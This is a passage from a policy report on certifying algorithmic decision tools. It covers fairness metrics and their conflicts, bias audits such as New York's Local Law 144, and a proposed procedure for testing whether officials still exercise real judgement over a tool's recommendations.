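These choices leave room for manipulation. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or models that give the most flattering figures. An outside assessor has less reason to do this than the vendor, but not every scheme requires an outside assessor. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies audit themselves every year and post the results on a public platform that would show whether a standards body had checked them.

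A certificate also has to lapse, because the vendor may update the tool and the people it scores may change. Ghani (2020) recommended in *Equitable Algorithms*, his testimony to a US House committee, that regulators decide when a system should "expire" and how its owner can renew it.

### Metrics that cannot all hold

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics. These are among the most common:

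- Statistical parity holds if the tool selects the same share of each group. Assessors often divide one group's selection rate by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means parity.
- Equalised odds holds if the tool's error rates are the same in each group. People who qualify have the same chance of selection whatever their group, and so do people who don't qualify.
- Calibration holds if a score means the same thing in each group. If 70% of men with a certain score qualify, so do 70% of women with that score.

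Equal selection rates and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ, meaning that a larger share of one group qualifies. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for a benefit, and 400 in group A and 200 in group B qualify. A tool that made no errors would select exactly those people, giving a selection ratio of 0.5. To achieve parity with the same total, it would have to select 300 from each group, refusing 100 people in A who qualify and accepting 100 in B who don't.

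Calibration can also conflict with equalised odds. Suppose a less accurate tool selects 80% of the people who qualify and 10% of those who don't, in both groups. In group A it selects 320 people who qualify and 60 who don't, so 84% of those selected qualify. In group B it selects 160 who qualify and 80 who don't, so 67% of those selected qualify. The error rates are equal, but a selected person is more likely to qualify in A than in B.

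The dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, was about two conflicting kinds of fairness. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) recounts the reply that the scores were equally calibrated for both groups. Both claims could be true, and later proofs showed that the two kinds of fairness are generally incompatible except in trivial cases.

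Choosing a metric is therefore a policy judgement. Ghani suggests asking which mistake harms people. If the decision punishes someone, false positives matter most. If it helps someone, as a sickness benefit does, the assessor should compare how often the tool refuses people who qualify across groups. Even then, the records may not show who qualified. Buyl and De Bie give the example of a model that uses arrests to measure crime, although police may watch one group more closely than another.

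### A single score for fairness

Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, proposed a complete certification procedure in which an independent agency combines several metrics into one number. For each protected attribute, such as sex or race, the agency first calculates a Bias Index:

BI = √( Σ (M_j − I_j)² / n )

Here M_j is the measured value of metric j, I_j is its ideal value and n is the number of metrics. The ideal is 0 for a metric that subtracts one group's rate from another's and 1 for a metric that divides them. The index is therefore a kind of average distance from perfect equality. The Fairness Score combines the indexes for all m attributes:

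FS = 1 − √( Σ BI_i² / m )

A score of 1 means every metric is at its ideal value. Agarwal and colleagues treat 0.9 or more as fair and suggest that agencies adjust this tolerance to suit the use.

The agency identifies the protected attributes, the privileged and unprivileged groups and the tolerance. It checks the training data for unequal rates of favourable outcomes between the groups, using both the difference and the ratio. After training, it runs the system on test data and uses three more metrics to compare the groups' error rates. It then checks each metric against the tolerance, calculates the score and decides whether to issue the certificate. If the developer withholds the training data, the agency skips the checks on it and notes this on the certificate. Because a system may keep learning, the agency should repeat the process periodically.

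Agarwal and colleagues tried this on seven versions of three public datasets. One dataset, from the 1994 US census, was used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For sex, the difference in the training data was −0.19 and the ratio was 0.36, since women were about a third as likely as men to earn that much. The three error metrics were 0.13, 0.10 and −0.11. These five values give a Bias Index of 0.31 for sex. The index was 0.19 for race and 0.49 for marital status, and the overall Fairness Score was 0.65.

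Only one of the seven versions scored above 0.9, and it shows what a single number can hide. It used German data that classify people as good or bad credit risks. With the original data the score was 0.896, just short of the mark. The researchers then balanced the training data by sex, which brought the two training-data metrics to their ideal values, and the score rose to 0.914. But the model's errors became less equal in two respects:

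| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Bad risks labelled good: men's rate minus women's | 13 points | 17 points |
| Good risks labelled good: men's rate minus women's | 7 points | −9 points |
| Fairness Score | 0.896 | 0.914 |

The third error metric averages these two gaps, so it improved when they began to cancel out. Some of the change may be chance, because the researchers tested each model on only 15% of the records. Still, a 17-point gap is well outside their 10-point tolerance. An agency that checked every metric separately would reject this model, while one that relied on the score would certify it.

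The insurance data produced the opposite problem. About 14% of men and 10% of women in the data had the favourable outcome, a difference of only 3 points but a ratio of 0.75. That ratio lowered the score to 0.89, below the threshold, yet Agarwal and colleagues reported no significant bias.

An applicant could also raise the score by adding an attribute. A system tested only for sex, with a Bias Index of 0.14, would score 0.86 and fail. If the agency also tested an attribute with no bias, the score would rise to 0.90 and the system would pass, though women would fare no better. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could manipulate the choice of attributes and groups, and leave the solution to later research.

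Their procedure checks each attribute separately because testing combinations is difficult. Suppose a tool selects 30% of white men, 70% of Black men, 70% of white women and 30% of Black women, and the four groups are equally large. It selects half of each sex and half of each race, so checking sex and race separately would show no difference in selection rates.

### From the score to a national standard

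In a second paper, *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment*, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022) argue that developers who rely on output metrics discover unfairness too late. The model divides a system's life into seven layers, each with its own checks: requirements, data collection, data preparation, the algorithm, training, independent audit and use.

The first layer comes closest to policy judgement. Developers have to document what they expect from the model, how people handle the problem now and how they decided what degree of bias to tolerate. But none of the 12 questions for this layer covers who had the authority to decide.

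Avinash Agarwal, who co-wrote both papers, works at India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body that issued its own fairness standard in 2023. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), the standard's assessment has three steps, beginning with a questionnaire in which the applicant assesses the risk of bias from the system's data, model and other components. The centre was concerned about telecoms networks, where a biased algorithm might give some regions or types of device worse access.

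The standard covers structured data, such as the columns of a spreadsheet, and models that learn from labelled examples. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) proposes extending it to images, free text and generative AI. Until then, an assessor could use the standard to evaluate a benefit score but would have little guidance on a chatbot like the one that judged the humanities grants.

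Engineers elsewhere can use IEEE 3198-2025, a standard from an international professional association (IEEE, 2025). It classifies the causes of unfairness in machine learning, defines the common metrics and describes how to calculate them and set up the tests, which should make two assessors' results easier to compare. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, sets requirements for an organisation's governance and risk management. These may help the organisation address bias, but the standard does not directly cover fairness. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a certificate describes a company's procedures or its tool's results.

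### New York's bias audits

New York City requires a simpler kind of assessment. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use a covered hiring tool only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor reports how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, including combinations such as Black women, and divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get the group's impact ratio. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

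US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group, though they call this four-fifths rule a rule of thumb. New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The audit is therefore a disclosure rather than a certificate that the tool passed.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor reports how many people in each group score above the median. But an employer may interview only the top tenth. Two groups could each have half their members above the median while one group got almost all the interviews.

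Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits, because the city had no public collection. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. The missing audits don't prove that most of these companies broke the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their software. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) is named after the resulting problem, that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or exempt from it.

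Wright and colleagues found 13 audit reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. These ratios may not be representative, because employers with worse results may have been more likely to decide that the law did not apply to them. Missing data can also change a ratio. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women and none of 40 people who did not state their sex. The women's ratio is 0.9 if those 40 are left out, but 0.64 if all of them were women. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that tools could often breach the four-fifths rule.

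The city did little to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, called enforcement "ineffective". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city's agency had found one. The agency has since promised to adopt most of his recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but those audits would still describe the tool, not the manager who makes the final choice.

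### When the tool passes and the decisions fail

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a training programme, and a tool selects 200 from each group. Officials review the 400 selections and reject 5% of those from group A and 35% of those from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Selected by the tool | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
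| Rejected by officials | 10 | 70 | |
| Accepted in the end | 190 | 130 | 0.68 |

An assessor who tested the tool would report perfect parity. The final ratio is below 0.8, but the certificate would remain valid because the tool has not changed. Ghani told Congress that a perfectly fair algorithm can lead to unfair results in this way. He also thinks a biased algorithm can be part of a fair system if the agency plans for its bias. Testing the algorithm alone can therefore make a system look fairer or less fair than it is.

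The final ratio does not show why the officials rejected more people from group B. They may be prejudiced, or they may have noticed that the tool overrated people in that group. Or perhaps no official treated the groups differently. After Kentucky introduced its pretrial risk tool, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) cites early work by Albright that attributed the disparity to judges overriding the tool more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) quotes a study by Stevenson with a different explanation. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in mixed urban ones, but within a county, releases of Black and white defendants rose by similar amounts.

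The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Retraining individual judges would not help much if the difference lies between counties. To tell which, an assessor would need to know the tool's output, the final decision and the office that handled each case.

### Advice that cannot make decisions less fair

People often follow only some of a tool's advice, and its developer cannot know in advance which parts. Ge and colleagues therefore look for advice that cannot make decisions less fair than they were without the tool, no matter which parts people follow or ignore. They call such advice compliance-robustly fair.

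Let π_H(x, a) be the probability that an official working alone approves a person with characteristics x from group a, and let π_A(x, a) be that probability under the tool's advice. Let c(x, a) be 1 if the official follows the advice for such people and 0 if she ignores it. The resulting approval probability, π_C, equals π_A where c is 1 and π_H where c is 0.

To measure unfairness, Ge and colleagues take the people who ought to be approved and compare their average chance of approval in each group:

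α(π) = | average for group 1 − average for group 0 |

The advice is compliance-robustly fair if

α(π_C) ≤ α(π_H) for every possible c.

Ge and colleagues prove that the advice meets this definition exactly when it satisfies three conditions. For people with the same characteristics, it must never be more generous than the official to the advantaged group, meaning the group that does better under the official alone. It must also never be less generous than she is to the disadvantaged group. Finally, its own gap between the groups must be no larger than hers.

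Suppose an official approves 60% of the deserving people in group 1 and 40% of those in group 0, a gap of 20 points. A tool that would approve 70% in both groups is fair by itself. But if she follows it only for group 1, she approves 70% against 40%, and the gap grows to 30 points. A tool that would approve 60% in both groups is safe because it doesn't widen the gap, which stays at 20 points if she ignores the tool for group 0 and disappears if she follows it.

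This safety reduces accuracy. With 100 deserving people in each group, the first tool would approve 140 if the official followed all its advice, and the second would approve 120. A third tool could approve 60% in group 1 and 70% in group 0, or 130 people. It would also be safe but would fail an ordinary fairness test because it treats the groups unequally. An assessor who insisted on equal rates would reject it in favour of the second tool, which would approve 10 fewer deserving people.

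Ge and colleagues show that advice sometimes cannot be fair by itself, safe under selective use and more accurate than the official all at once. This can happen when the official already predicts well but the most accurate decisions are themselves unequal. If the official treats the groups perfectly equally, the only safe advice is to repeat the official's own decisions, which makes the tool pointless.

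They tested the idea on Virginia's sentencing records. They estimated how each judge decided alone from 15,106 cases that predated the state's risk tool, then simulated other kinds of advice in 7,327 later cases. Advice designed only for accuracy made decisions less fair for 54% of the 170 judges. Advice that met an ordinary fairness test made decisions less fair for 14% of judges and less accurate for 27%. Compliance-robust advice reduced fairness for only two judges, by a negligible amount.

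The simulation assumes that judges would have followed the new advice as they followed the old. The fairness guarantee does not need that assumption, but it does rely on estimates of how each judge decides alone. If those estimates are wrong by up to 2 percentage points, the gap between groups could grow by as much as 8. The advice can also vary with the defendant's race and was built separately for each judge, so two people with the same record could get different recommendations. A court might reject that, and it is hard to reconcile with the aim of treating like cases alike.

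### Whether fairness metrics ask too little

Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks the approach starts from the wrong question. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. People could still object to jailing a defendant for a crime he might commit, or to a score he could not understand or challenge. Comparing groups cannot resolve these objections, because they concern what the state owes every defendant.

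Vendors of hiring tools advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts who will do a job well. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf behind her or glasses to her face. A tool that picked people at random would satisfy both statistical parity and equalised odds, apart from chance variation, without helping an employer predict who will do the job well.

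He argues that fairness belongs to the whole organisation that makes decisions, so looking for it in an algorithm's statistics is a category error. He would rather ask how to design an "algorithmic bureaucracy": who sets its goals, how software turns them into policy, and how people decide and review individual cases. For example, people whom governments wrongly accused of welfare fraud often had no way to appeal. In organ transplants, he says, algorithms have prioritised maximising total benefit over other values, a large change in medical ethics that apparently happened with little public debate. That change would be de facto policy if nobody with authority adopted it, and a low Bias Index would not reveal it.

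Some disparities also raise political questions that no metric can settle. When Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016, it said it considered cost and efficiency. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying area. A ratio can measure this disparity, but Narayanan thinks the public should debate how far a company must compensate for past injustice.

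His argument is a good reason to distrust a certificate that contains only metrics, but a weaker reason to stop calculating them. He credits the algorithmic fairness movement with some successes. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool after finding it was biased against women, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it singled out people from poorer areas. A claimant who sees only her own refusal cannot know that the agency refuses people like her more often, so someone has to compare refusal rates between groups.

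In their textbook, Narayanan and his co-authors describe metrics as "at best diagnostics" that may reveal discrimination in the wider system, and say that designers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. An agency that followed this advice would examine the case files if the ratio were 0.68, and would still check its appeals and the accuracy of its tool if the ratio were 1. Ghani wants regulators to monitor both the algorithm and the human decisions that follow it for as long as an agency uses the system. The same metrics would then cover the 70 people from group B whom the officials rejected.

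## How a certificate could test whether human judgement survives

An assessor who tracked final decisions could find that officials rejected far more people from group B, but would still not know whether anyone had thought about those cases. A certificate could cover that too, but the assessor would have to find out whether a person's view of the evidence can change the outcome, which fairness metrics do not measure.

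### Whether judgement belongs in a fairness certificate

An agency can have either equal treatment or human judgement without the other. Suppose the benefit score refuses the same share of qualified men and women, and officials sign every recommendation without considering the claimants' evidence. The tool would still pass an ordinary fairness test. In another office, officials might read every file and correct many of the score's mistakes, but do so more often for men than for women. Their judgement would then affect the outcomes, which would be unequal.

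Procedural fairness, which concerns how a body reaches its decisions, connects the two. It usually includes a hearing, reasons and a chance of correction. The warehouse worker may send a letter about his painkillers, receive a paragraph of reasons and file an appeal. But if the official would have signed the refusal whatever the letter said, the worker has not had a hearing in any useful sense. Comparing refusal rates would not reveal this, because the office ignores everyone's letters equally.

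Some groups may also get less human judgement than others. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers whose hiring managers considered the successful candidates' scores, profiles and answers but rubber-stamped the rejection of low-scoring candidates. If 60% of one group and 30% of another get low scores, a manager considers 40% of the first group's applications and 70% of the second's. The rejection rates would show that the first group did worse, but not that a program alone had judged most of its members.

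There is a good case for a separate certificate. An agency that failed the test of judgement could still advertise itself as "certified fair" because its selection rates were equal. The evidence also differs, since an assessor can calculate selection rates from records but may have to study officials for months. And some decisions are fair without an official judging each case. A council that automates parking fines under a published rule, for example, would fail a test that required this.

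These objections are stronger against a single combined score than against testing judgement. An assessor could report equality and judgement separately in one document, so that a good result on one does not offset a bad result on the other. Where a legislature has openly chosen full automation, the assessor could skip the tests of officials but still check who set the rule, whether appeals work and how outcomes differ between groups. An agency that claims its tool only advises officials should have to show this before it gets a fairness certificate.

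### What the assessor would certify

The six steps below draw on existing methods and documented failures, but nobody has tested them as a single procedure. They apply to a tool together with the people who use it in one setting, because the same benefit score could support good decisions where officials have 30 minutes per file and displace their judgement where they have three minutes. The certificate would therefore name the software version, the threshold, the office, the usual caseload and the dates of the test.

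Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, in *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, similarly propose a different certificate for each intended use of an AI system. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by a working group of academics, companies and certification experts, warns that people often think a certificate covers a product when it covers only an organisation's management procedures. It calls for joint certificates that cover both. To test human judgement, an assessor would also have to observe the officials.

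### Step 1: Trace who chose the rule

The assessor asks who chose the goal, prediction target, threshold and available recommendations, on what authority, and which alternatives they considered. Dated minutes, contracts and software settings are better evidence than a manager's recollection. The assessor also asks who can change each choice today, and has the agency try a different threshold on a copy of the system to confirm that the agency can change it.

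The benefits agency would pass if a body with authority had chosen the threshold of 60, knowing how it affects the balance between wrongful awards and wrongful refusals, and could still change it. The agency would fail if the threshold came with the software and nobody had considered it, or if only the vendor could change it.

Mulligan and Bamberger's work on procurement supports this step by showing how agencies buy policy choices without noticing them. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, similarly argue that AI systems often obscure the policy decisions behind them. They drew on existing research and a group of experts to propose an audit scorecard with 56 criteria covering a system's data, model, code and wider use.

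An organisation can pass this step with a bad goal. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, describes a flight-booking program that American Airlines supplied to other airlines in the 1980s. The program listed American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive, and the company's president told Congress that this was the competitive reason for building it. Someone with authority had plainly chosen that criterion. The assessor should therefore publish the goal to let people object to it.

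### Step 2: Withhold the recommendation at random

The tool produces a recommendation for every case, but the software hides it from the official in a random selection of them. The assessor then compares the decisions made with and without the recommendation. The Dane County bail trial used this method and found that seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a standard error of 2.0 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 9.5 points. The trial had nearly 1,900 cases. With 200, the margin would have been about 12 points either way, too wide to distinguish this effect from none.

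In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on AI and judges and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But the effects in Kentucky were larger, so an assessor cannot assume that a decision aid's effect will be small.

A useful tool should change some decisions, so a change alone does not mean failure. The assessor should look at the cases where the tool was wrong. Suppose independent doctors review a sample of claims and find 80 wrong recommendations, half of them hidden from the officials and half shown. Officials reach the right decision in 28 of the 40 hidden cases but only 12 of the 40 shown. Seeing the wrong recommendation has cut their accuracy from 70% to 30%, a drop of 40 points with a confidence interval of about 20 to 60. The office fails because its officials could have decided most of these cases correctly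 on their own but deferred to the tool.

If the officials got 27 of the shown cases right, the drop would be only 2.5 points. That would be encouraging, but with so few cases the true drop could still be as large as 23 points. For a clear pass, the assessor would need more cases and an interval that excluded any drop the agency considered serious.

Random withholding can mislead when officials are already used to the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they use a tool. The problem is easiest to see with invented figures for the share of right decisions that different officials would make on the same day:

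| Experience with the tool | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 75% |
| Have it today for the first time | 82% |
| Have had it throughout | 78% |
| Had it until today, when the agency took it away | 68% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that an assessor could calculate from such figures. The immediate effect of getting the tool is 82 − 75, a gain of 7 points. The habituation effect of using it repeatedly is 78 − 82, a loss of 4. The global effect of adopting the tool is the sum of these two, 78 − 75, a gain of 3. The skilling effect is 68 − 75, so officials who lose the tool do 7 points worse than those who never had it.

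If officials had come to depend on the tool and an assessor hid its recommendation in some cases, the officials' accuracy would be about 78% with the recommendation and 68% without it. The tool would seem to add 10 points, although adopting it had added only 3, because the officials' accuracy without it had fallen from about 75% to 68%.

Wang and Baiocchi would separate these effects by randomly assigning officials to different schedules. Some would always have the tool, some would never have it, and the rest would start or stop using it on staggered dates. They tested this design with mathematics and simulations, not in a working agency. The design also needs a large staff, so a small office might have to withhold recommendations case by case instead and state the likely bias in the certificate.

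### Step 3: Plant known errors

In a seeded-error test, the assessor places outputs known to be wrong among real ones and counts how many the officials catch. The ICO's *Human review* lists a similar method, "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, as a way to ensure that their input is meaningful. Organisations can consider this method but are not required to use it.

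No real person's benefit should depend on the test. The assessor could copy closed cases, change the names and dates, and put the copies in the officials' ordinary queue. The software would block any letter or payment for these copies, and a supervisor outside the office would hold a list of them in case the block failed. The agency would have to allow time for the extra files so that real claimants did not wait longer.

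Suppose ten officials share 300 test files over six months, 100 with wrong outputs and 200 with correct ones. Each official would get slightly more than one a week, too few to make errors seem unusually common. The test must include correct outputs because otherwise an official who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

The errors should include wrongful refusals as well as wrongful awards, since the ICO found managers rubber-stamping only rejections. Some files should also lack something, such as a specialist's report that the claimant says she sent. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People may not miss the same things as AI reviewers, but a test without omissions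 could make an office look safer than it is.

*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, found that human experts also had trouble spotting the AI's errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct outputs. They rarely changed their own ratings, revising 21% where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. What people say about an output can therefore be a poor guide to what they decide, so an assessor should record both.

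The result would be encouraging if officials overrode many of the planted errors but few of the correct outputs, and gave reasons that identified the mistakes. Similar override rates for both would be a failure, because they would mean the officials could not tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

### Step 4: Retest staff without the tool

Officials decide a set of files without the tool before the agency introduces it, and a different set of equal difficulty, also without the tool, a year later. Comparing their performance on the two sets gives the skilling effect, which was a loss of 7 points in the table above. A control group that never used the tool would show whether something else, such as a heavier workload, had changed their performance. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such group.

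The agency has to decide beforehand how large a loss of accuracy it would accept. Suppose 20 officials each decide 20 files before the tool is introduced and 20 more a year later, and their accuracy falls from 75% to 71%. If all the decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 10. An agency that would accept a loss of up to 5 points has not passed, even though the fall could be chance, and it would need to test more files to rule out a larger loss.

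New officials have no earlier score, so the assessor could compare their results with those of recruits who trained without the tool or, if there are none, with those of earlier recruits. New officials who cannot decide ordinary claims unaided may also be unable to recognise when the tool is wrong. The programming trial offers some support for this, but it lasted only about an hour, so nobody knows how often to retest officials.

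### Step 5: Check whether appeals change outcomes

The assessor first checks whether claimants can submit new evidence and whether the person deciding the appeal can depart from the algorithm's output. A low success rate for appeals is hard to interpret because it may mean most of the original decisions were right, so the assessor should have independent experts review a sample of failed appeals. If they would have allowed 15 of 60, the estimated error rate among failed appeals is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 36%. Reviewing a sample of refusals that nobody appealed would show whether the process misses people who give up.

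An agency would pass if good evidence usually changed the result and officials looked for other claimants affected by the same mistake. Australia's welfare agency would have failed because it corrected only the debts of people who appealed. South Africa's grant agency would also have failed, because applicants could not submit new evidence.

This step has weaker research support than random withholding or seeded errors. It relies on those documented failures and on ordinary sampling, and no trial has shown which way of checking appeals works best.

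### Step 6: Measure group differences in final decisions

The assessor calculates the usual fairness metrics for the tool's outputs, the decisions after officials have reviewed them, and the results after appeals. Comparing them shows at which stage a difference between groups arises. Ghani recommends that regulators monitor the human decisions as well as the algorithm, which supports this step.

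The Dane County trial suggests why a certificate needs to test more than the algorithm's outputs. The risk scores did not use gender. Yet Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that seeing the recommendation helped the judge avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions for women, whatever their risk, and encouraged stricter decisions for men the tool classified as risky.

The seeded-error test can also show whether officials protect some groups better than others. Suppose the assessor plants 50 wrongful refusals of men and 50 of women in otherwise similar files. Officials catch 30 of the errors affecting men and 20 of those affecting women. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 39, so women probably get less protection from the tool's mistakes.

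To pass, the office would have to keep differences between groups, both in final decisions and in caught errors, within limits that the agency had set and justified in advance. If a difference is large, the assessor should examine the files before blaming the officials, because the tool may have been less accurate for one group. The cases where the recommendation was hidden would also show how officials decide without the tool, which an agency needs to know if it wants to ensure that the tool's advice cannot make their decisions less fair.

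### Why the numbers do not supply a pass mark

Suppose officials catch 60 of the 100 planted errors. The approximate 95% interval for their true catch rate is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100)

or about 50% to 70%. If they caught 12 of 20, the rate would also be 60%, but the interval would run from about 39% to 81%. Ten errors for each official are too few to rank individuals, since the interval for someone who caught 6 of 10 would be roughly 30% to 90%.

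Even the first interval is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 100 results were independent. Each of the ten officials saw ten errors, and some officials are more careful than others. A standard correction divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of errors per official and ρ is the correlation between results from the same official. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 100 results carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. The interval widens to about 47% to 73%.

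If officials also override 20 of the 200 right outputs, or 10%, the override gap is 0.50, with an interval from about 0.40 to 0.60 before any correction for differences between officials. Because the interval excludes zero, the officials can to some extent tell when the tool is wrong. The assessor still cannot say whether they do so well enough, because that depends on how common the tool's errors are and how much each kind of mistake matters.

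Suppose the tool recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong. At the rates above, officials reverse 30 of the wrong refusals and 95 of the right ones. If a wrongful award is as bad as a wrongful refusal, their reversals do more harm than good, because they add 95 mistakes and correct only 30. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, the 30 corrections count as 120, which outweighs the 95 wrongful awards. The pass mark therefore depends on how the two errors are weighted, and someone with authority has to choose those weights.

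The score also depends on how hard the errors are and how much checking the agency allows. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure. The model caught about a third of the errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts and all of them when it could look up nine. These rates do not apply to benefits officials, but an agency could similarly improve its score by giving staff more time than usual during the test. The assessor therefore has to keep the caseload normal and publish examples of the errors after the test. Litvak did not know how closely his planted errors resembled those in real papers, and an assessor would have the same problem, though basing the errors on mistakes found in earlier appeals would help.

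A sensible minimum is that the review does more good than harm under the agency's published weights. The agency might set a higher standard after comparing the results with those of officials who work without the tool.

### How certification could fail

Officials may check more carefully when they know they are being tested. The assessor can reduce this effect by spreading the test files over several months without identifying them. Staff should still know that the agency runs such tests, since secret surveillance would damage trust. Buckley and colleagues recommend a similar approach for automated tests, where operators know an assessment's goals and structure but not the test data. The assessor could also compare the time officials spend on ordinary files before, during and after the test. Even then, the result may show officials at their most careful, and the assessor should note this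 in the certificate.

An office might also stage overrides. If it has to override 5% of recommendations, managers could tell staff to reverse a few cases where nobody will complain, or to change awards by £1. Such overrides would raise the rate without showing any judgement, like the random ones in Office C, so no step uses an override rate as a target. Officials would instead have to reverse the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, which is difficult to fake unless they know which files are planted. The assessor therefore has to replace the planted files after each test and watch for leaks.

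Software updates are harder to deal with. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report points out that AI systems change gradually and questions whether anyone can reproduce past versions, while certification often assumes a fixed product. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout a trial. If a vendor updates its model every month, the results of a year-long trial may describe a version no longer in use.

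An agency could freeze the tool's version during the test and require the vendor to report later changes. The assessor would run the old test files through each new version. If hardly any outputs changed, the certificate could stand until it expired. A new threshold, a removed recommendation or a different screen would suspend the certificate until officials had repeated the seeded-error test, because these changes can alter what people decide even if the model's accuracy stays the same. An agency that cannot freeze or monitor the tool should not get a certificate.

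An assessor who depends on applicants for income has a reason to please them. An applicant could also hire several assessors and publish only the best result. A regulator could prevent this by collecting the fees, assigning the assessors and publishing every application, including failed and withdrawn ones. It could also repeat a random sample of the tests. These measures would cost more and would not remove every conflict, since a regulator may want to protect a tool that its own government uses.

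The last danger is that buyers treat the certificate as the decision to deploy. A minister might approve a benefit score because it is "certified", without asking whether the agency needs it or whether better training for officials would help more. The assessor's pass mark would then become de facto policy, because it would determine which tools the government uses even though nobody with authority had decided that it should.

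Procurement could make this more likely. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report recommends that governments favour certified systems when they buy AI, because developers and assessors will not invest without demand. A government that does so can still require a named official to explain why the agency should use the tool at all, and what the alternatives were. The certificate would be part of the evidence, and the assessor should state in it which questions the test did not cover.

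### Who could issue the certificate

A vendor alone cannot certify judgement because it does not control the office where people use its product. An agency has access and could run the tests for its own use, but it has an interest in the result. An outside assessor is more credible, provided its team understands statistics, benefits law and, for a sickness benefit, medicine.

In other fields, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute report, a national body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredits the organisations that test products or procedures against a published standard and issue certificates. The report argues that governments have to set the objectives, because they have democratic backing that technical standards bodies lack. For the benefit score, a legislature or minister would decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful award, an accredited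 assessor would measure what officials do, and the agency would decide whether to use the tool.

California is building part of such a system. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes one of the legislators behind them as saying that industry should not "grade its own homework". From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that a later executive order brought the registry's opening forward to 2027.

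The law bars auditors from evaluating their own work or seeking a job with an organisation while they are auditing it. An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was an employee of the audited organisation with material responsibility for the audited system. But reasonable payment from that organisation does not by itself count as a conflict of interest, so auditors still have their main incentive to please it. Audit reports must describe the audit's limitations, including gaps in the evidence, and the state must declare on the registry that registration is not an endorsement.

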